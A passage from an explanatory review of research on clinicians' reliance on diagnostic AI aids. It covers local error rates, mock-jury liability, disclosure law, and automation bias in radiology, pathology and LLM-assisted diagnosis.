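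Flags from different readers can also differ in value. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial of breast screening, radiologists met to decide whether to recall women whose mammograms a reader had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone and 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone. Cancer was found in 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag and 3.4% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag. These last two figures exaggerate the AI's advantage, since the radiologists may have recalled only the most suspicious of its cases. Among all flagged women, recall led to a cancer diagnosis for about 1% of those flagged by the AI alone and 0.5% of those flagged by one radiologist alone.

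### When the test cases differ from the hospital's

A stated accuracy can be true and still mislead a hospital whose patients are unlike those in the developer's tests. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2024) describes an emergency department that used software for four weeks to look for blocked large arteries in patients with suspected stroke. Two of the 48 patients had such a blockage. The software detected both and correctly cleared 92% of the others, so its overall accuracy was about 92%. But 67% of its alarms, about four out of six, were false.

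The manufacturer had reported that 95% to 98% of alarms were correct. But 45% to 62% of patients in its tests had a blockage, compared with 4% at the hospital. Radiologists came to see the software as inaccurate, and the hospital withdrew it.

Scaringi and colleagues think the likely explanation is a cognitive bias called the accuracy paradox, in which people judge an accurate test to be inaccurate because it raises many false alarms, but they did not test this. The radiologists were right that most of the alarms were false. The hospital also had only two blockages, too few to establish that the software rarely missed one. Still, the case illustrates how observed errors can outweigh a good stated figure, and the researchers recommend giving radiologists figures based on a disease rate similar to that among their own patients.

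Recalculating for local patients works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and in pathology they may not. Chatzistamou (2026) warns in *The Most Important AI Skill?* that a model from one institution may perform differently at laboratories that use other stains, scanners or tissue-processing methods, or that serve different patients. Rosbach and colleagues attribute their cell-detection model's errors to differences between image collections.

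Some models transfer better. Polit and colleagues cite one that predicted whether the breast tumours of 3,474 patients from several countries had oestrogen receptors. Given one tumour with receptors and one without, it scored the first higher about 92% of the time. They also report that newer models, pretrained on millions of tissue images, generalise better across institutions and scanners. A pathologist still needs to know whether anyone has tested the aid on slides like hers.

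### Showing radiologists both error rates

Many AI aids in radiology give a score instead of a yes or no, which makes a single accuracy figure even harder to apply. One mammography aid scores suspicion from 1 to 10, another uses percentages, and a software update can change what a score means. In *Is a score enough?*, Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) propose showing two error rates on screen with each score. They treat the score as a cut-off and suppose that the hospital flagged every case at or above it. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that are normal, and the false omission rate is the share of unflagged cases that are abnormal. Hospitals would calculate both from their own past cases wherever possible.

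In one example, a mammogram scores 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The radiologist learns that 98% of mammograms scoring 0.2 or higher are normal, and that 0.24% of those scoring lower contain cancer. She does not have to calculate these rates from sensitivity, specificity and how common the disease is. People often overestimate the chance of disease when they do that calculation.

Chung, Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *A universal translator for AI scores*, calculated the false discovery and false omission rates of an open-source aid on 130,712 mammograms, 907 of which were positive for cancer. With the cut-off near the bottom of the scale, the false discovery rate was 99.27% and the false omission rate was 0.03%. With the cut-off near the top, the rates were 60.98% and 0.65%.

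The false omission rate at the highest cut-off, 0.65%, is low mainly because only 0.69% of all the mammograms were positive. A radiologist who sees a score below that cut-off therefore learns almost nothing beyond the overall frequency of cancer. She needs to know that frequency to interpret a false omission rate.

The false discovery rate combines every case at or above the cut-off, including those with much higher scores. If cancer becomes more likely as the score rises, a mammogram that scores exactly 0.2, the cut-off, is more likely to be normal than the 98% false discovery rate suggests. The share of cancers among mammograms with similar scores would be more useful to a radiologist deciding about that patient, although a hospital might have too few past cases to estimate it well.

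Bernstein and colleagues expect the error rates to make radiologists more consistent and more accurate, mainly by reducing false positives. To test this, they propose that radiologists read the same cases twice, about 30 days apart, once with the score alone and once with the score and both error rates. Half would start with each version. No one seems to have published a completed trial of this kind with clinicians. The wording would also need testing, since restating a percentage as a frequency changed its effect on lay participants in Lai and Tan's study.

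A related experiment gives little reason to expect that more information alone will change clinicians' opinions. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) asked 420 American family and internal medicine doctors to imagine using an aid called MedAssist to help decide on a prescription or a referral. Giving some doctors more information about the aid made no significant difference to their confidence, their ratings of the aid or the decisions they said they would make. Doctors who had used AI before, or knew more about it, gave higher ratings for how much it had improved their care. The experiment varied the amount of information rather than an error rate, and the patients were imaginary. About 4% of the doctors sampled took part.

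### Error rates before a mock jury

Researchers have tested how disclosing false discovery and false omission rates affects members of the public acting as jurors. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the experiment, which Grayson Baird of Brown University led and *NEJM AI* published in 2025. The 1,334 participants read about a radiologist on trial for missing either a brain bleed (652 people) or a cancer (682), then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Those who decided the radiologist had not met it sided with the plaintiff, the patient or family who had sued.

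Within each case, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions:

| Version | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, false omission rate of 1% disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, false discovery rate of 50% disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

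In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist fared worse if the AI had found the bleed, but disclosing that half of the AI's positive results were false removed that disadvantage. Disclosure also helped when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed. The effects were smaller in the cancer case, at seven and six percentage points. If the five groups were equal in size, each of those differences has a margin of error of 10 to 12 points, so the cancer case alone does not establish that disclosure helped.

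Michael Bernstein, a psychologist and the paper's lead author, suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think AI is "magic and gets everything perfect". Disclosing an error rate would correct that belief. This explains the effect of the 50% rate well, but the effect of the 1% rate has another possible explanation. People may reason that an AI that misses so little must be very good, so a bleed it missed was probably hard to see. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it compared only one value of each rate with no rate at all, as the Gleason experiment did with its accuracy figure. Testing a false omission rate of 10% would help separate them, because under the second explanation it should protect the radiologist less.

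The jurors' responses are weak evidence about clinicians. Brown University quotes Bernstein as saying that the sample included "only everyday people" and no radiologists. The jurors had no scan to examine and no first impression to weigh against the AI's result. They also knew that the abnormality was there, which a clinician has to determine. And they were judging someone else's blame rather than making a diagnosis. A person could excuse a radiologist for overruling an unreliable AI and still follow the same AI when reading a scan.

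The results could affect clinicians indirectly if fear of being sued makes them reluctant to overrule an AI aid. In the AJMC interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that telling people the error rates reduces the radiologist's legal liability. That applies at most where lay juries decide liability. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues note that court-appointed experts determine liability in some legal systems, and that earlier research had not established whether these experts judge as lay jurors do.

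### What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act will require the instructions for a high-risk AI system to state its level of accuracy, the metrics used, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. High-risk systems include medical AI that needs an outside body's approval. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The EU's regulation on diagnostic tests, which also covers software that analyses tissue samples, already requires instructions to include performance characteristics such as sensitivity and specificity, although older products have extra time to comply.

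The US Food and Drug Administration has long required the labelling of diagnostic products to include information on accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity, where appropriate. Neither its rule nor the European ones require the software to show these figures beside each result, or the developer to recalculate them for a particular hospital's patients.

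## How clinicians weigh AI advice against their own judgement

Clinicians might not act on an AI tool's error rates even if the software showed them beside each result. A pathologist who knows that an AI aid is right 95% of the time still has to combine its answer with her own. She may have a good reason to disregard the figure, for instance if the aid would be more accurate than she is whether it was right 90% or 95% of the time. But experiments with doctors and medical students suggest that people also misjudge AI advice.

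### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed analysis in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper revised in November 2025. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, with or without predictions from an AI model and with or without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists gave the probability that each abnormality was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Five chest specialists at another hospital supplied the reference labels.

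Every radiologist saw evidence of the AI's accuracy before starting. The training materials gave its performance figures, compared it with radiologists in earlier research, and showed its output for 50 example patients. The radiologists then had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

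To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal Bayesian reader, who combines evidence exactly as the rules of probability require. They used data from 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without the AI. A statistical model estimated how likely each abnormality really was, given both the radiologist's unaided judgement and the AI's prediction. The researchers then estimated two weights:

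log odds with the AI = (b × AI evidence) + (d × log odds without the AI)

The AI evidence is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the rate at which the AI gives that prediction when the abnormality is present divided by the rate when it is absent. The ideal reader gives both weights a value of 1 and counts as AI evidence only what the AI adds to her own reading. In the version that best fitted the radiologists' answers, the AI's weight (b) was 0.26 and their own (d) was 0.87.

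Suppose a radiologist is undecided, at 50%, and the AI gives a prediction that is ten times as common when the abnormality is present. An ideal reader with no other information would move to 91%. With a weight of 0.26, the radiologist would move to only about 65%. (This and the following examples leave out the model's constant term.)

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but this does not explain why it failed to help, because even a small adjustment towards the right answer is an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although both had looked at the same X-ray.

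For example, suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the probability at 30%. If the AI's prediction is based only on that shadow, it adds no information, and she should stay at 30%. But the AI's 30% is well above the usual 10%, so she treats it as further evidence and moves to about 40%, even with the low weight of 0.26.

The researchers sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI as independent:

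| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, but no further than it should go | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
| Moves the estimate the right way, but too far | 53.8% | +3.3 points |
| Moves the estimate the wrong way | 21.5% | +4.3 points |

Weighted by their share of readings, the changes add up to almost exactly zero. The AI helped considerably in a quarter of the readings and did a little harm in the rest. The harm was concentrated in readings where the AI was uncertain or the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

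Underweighting an aid's advice could also weaken the effect of its stated accuracy. An ideal reader choosing between two answers switches to the aid's answer whenever its accuracy exceeds her certainty in her own. If she weighted the aid's advice as the radiologists did, she would switch only when she was less than about 60% sure for an aid with 80% accuracy, or less than about 71% sure for one with 95% accuracy. Raising the stated accuracy from 80% to 95% would change her answer only when she was between about 60% and 71% sure, which may be rare for an experienced pathologist.

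The experiment did not test that calculation, because it gave every radiologist the same information about the AI's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether the radiologists combined the evidence badly or combined it well but held mistaken beliefs about the AI. Stating the AI's accuracy might correct a mistaken belief, but it would not improve how radiologists combine evidence. The survey answers suggest that few radiologists thought the AI was poor, though a radiologist might accept its published results and still doubt its accuracy on these patients.

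The researchers had not preregistered the analysis of weights. The AI's weight was 0.26 in the best-fitting version of the model, and 0.23 and 0.49 in the two that fitted less well, so the finding that radiologists underweighted the AI is firmer than the exact figure. The dermatologists who seldom switched to the AI's answer were similarly reluctant. But the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study moved almost halfway towards the AI's estimate of tumour cells, so clinicians do not resist AI advice in every task.

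### Explanations that also strengthened wrong advice

Clinicians may respond more to how convincing AI advice sounds than to how often it is right. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, tested the effect of explanations on 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 written cases, dividing 100 points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right treatment, then dividing them again after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o. Half the students also saw the model's explanation of its advice.

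Over the 3,855 decisions, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. Another version of the paper, *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), reports a gain of 6.3 points and a loss of 4.9 from the same number of decisions. The effects are in the same direction in both versions, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

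The AI was right in 73.4% of cases. With the first pair of figures, the average gain from explanations would be

(0.734 × 4.3) − (0.266 × 4.6) ≈ 1.9 points.

Khanna and colleagues give 3.2 points, which is what the gains alone would produce without subtracting the losses.

The researchers attribute the pattern to how language models write. GPT-4o can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, whereas a person explaining a weak diagnosis might hesitate or hedge, so the model's fluency is a poor guide to its accuracy. The students shifted their points as if explained advice were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Both figures exceed the advice's true accuracy of 73%, but the difference between them suggests the students could partly tell good advice from bad.

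Explanations caused only some of this overconfidence in the AI. They added 4.3 points to the AI accuracy implied by the students' behaviour, so the students must have relied on the AI too much even without explanations.

Explanations of wrong advice did harm even when the AI showed its own uncertainty. Some students saw a single recommended drug, while others saw two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered performance by 6.6 points with the probabilities and 3.1 points without them. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a persuasive explanation makes students too sure of a drug given only a 70% probability. These probabilities applied to individual cases, so the result does not show how an explanation would interact with an overall accuracy figure.

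Those participants were students, but related evidence comes from doctors. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with different kinds of AI explanation, and they relied too much on the AI when the explanations were written. Correct statements in an explanation could mislead them into accepting a wrong diagnosis. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

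Other explanations have made wrong advice less persuasive. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports that in an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong AI advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%) when they saw it from the start, but in 32 of 180 (18%) when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 implies a smaller reduction than the raw counts, which give about 0.38. A radiologist can look at the highlighted area and see that nothing is there, whereas a written argument may be harder to check.

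These results are another reason to test an accuracy figure and an explanation separately, which the Gleason experiment did not do. If people rely on the AI more when they see both, the explanation may have caused the whole increase. Average accuracy can also hide an explanation's effect. With a gain of 4.3 points when the AI is right and a loss of 4.6 when it is wrong, an explanation would leave average accuracy unchanged if the AI was right about 52% of the time, even though it was changing many decisions.

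That last problem did not affect the Gleason experiment, because all the AI advice in it was correct. A persuasive explanation should therefore have raised participants' scores. But the participants read only a general description of how the algorithm worked, which is unlikely to persuade in the same way as an argument about the specific patient.

### Less searching when the AI missed a cancer

The two mechanisms above assume that the clinician has formed an opinion to weigh against the AI's. She may never form one if the AI's output changes where she looks. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience from the English breast screening programme. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided, then reread them six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas.

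The drop in median sensitivity from 71% to 39% mentioned earlier occurred on 14 cancers that the AI had missed, which the researchers had deliberately included. This is roughly a drop from ten cancers found to five or six. The readers also looked at fewer points per second on these mammograms, 0.44 compared with 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that readers searched less and paused less often when the AI failed to highlight the right area.

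If this explanation is correct, a reader who has not noticed a lesion sees no disagreement with the AI to resolve, so an accuracy figure cannot help her resolve it, however much she distrusts the AI. Knowing that the AI misses many cancers could still lead readers to search unmarked areas more carefully, but the experiment did not vary what they knew about its accuracy.

The evidence for the drop in sensitivity is much stronger than the evidence that reduced searching caused it. Sensitivity fell by almost half, but gaze changed by only about 6%, or one fewer fixation (a point where the eye rests) in a 30-second reading. Readers may have searched less because they had already decided that the mammogram was normal.

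The results for false alarms also complicate the attention account, because shorter fixations accompanied better decisions. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity was 21% without the marks and 39% with them. Their fixations on these mammograms were slightly shorter with the marks, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. (AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues report them for the false alarms.)

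The readers may have become less willing to recall any woman in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Low scores on the AI's marks may also have reassured them. In one normal case that AuntMinnie shows, the AI gave its three marks scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two. All the readers worked unaided first, so the design cannot separate the AI's effect from other changes between the rounds.

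AI marks can also draw attention to the right place. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports an experiment with 150 mammograms, half from women with breast cancer, in which radiologists distinguished the cancers from the normal cases better with an AI aid. Hall (2025) adds that the 12 radiologists spent more time looking at the lesions with the aid, though their sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly. The two eye-tracking experiments are compatible if marks guide the eye, because this would help radiologists find cancers the AI marks but make them more likely to miss those it does not mark.

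Taib and colleagues' readers had little experience working with AI, and the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test, so the size of the effect could be different in routine screening. Hall quotes an editorial by Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, who warns that readers used to an AI's good performance might overlook a decline after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on representative cases.

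### Doctors who had trained to question AI

A doctor can know that an AI makes mistakes without knowing which of its answers are wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this problem, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations.

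Half the physicians received recommendations with no deliberate errors, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the answers for diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group without inserted errors and 73.3% in the group with them, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

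These averages include three cases in which the second group also received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases, so the physicians resisted or avoided much of the bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger than the average.

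Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group that worked without AI, so some of the difference may have come from losing the benefit of good advice, rather than from bad advice overturning judgements that would have been right. A physician with limited time could also be fully aware that AI makes mistakes and still follow wrong advice because she lacks the medical knowledge to recognise it.

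A later trial suggests that physicians trained in AI do better when they have help spotting its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 such physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating derived from three other language models and shown with a traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

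This is a rare positive result from an experiment that showed doctors an accuracy figure, but the figure may have contributed nothing. Every physician who saw it also saw case-by-case ratings, and only those ratings could help them spot the three flawed recommendations. The accuracy figure also described ChatGPT's normal performance, while the researchers had tampered with half the recommendations in the trial.

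### Could these mechanisms explain the Gleason result?

Some of these effects appeared in experiments with clinicians. Radiologists gave the AI less weight than an ideal reader would, mammogram readers found fewer cancers when the AI missed them, and trained physicians did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. The evidence that fluent explanations cause harm is clearest for medical students, though some studies that included doctors also support it.

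The mental processes behind these effects are less certain. Agarwal and colleagues inferred from a model that radiologists treated the AI as independent. Taib and colleagues measured gaze but did not manipulate it, so they could not show that reduced searching caused the missed cancers. The trial in Pakistan did not test whether physicians recognised a risk of error and failed to act on it.

None of these experiments tested what caused the null result among pathologists. Underweighting of the AI's advice fits that result best, since participants seem to have corrected only about 38% of the errors they would have made alone. But the Gleason experiment was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect of the accuracy information on reliance, so there may be no lack of response to explain.

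The other mechanisms had less chance to affect the results. The aid's advice was always right, so participants had no errors to detect and could look less carefully and still answer correctly if they followed it. To test these explanations, researchers would need to vary the stated accuracy, include some wrong recommendations, and record pathologists' first judgements, their beliefs about the aid and where they looked on the slides.
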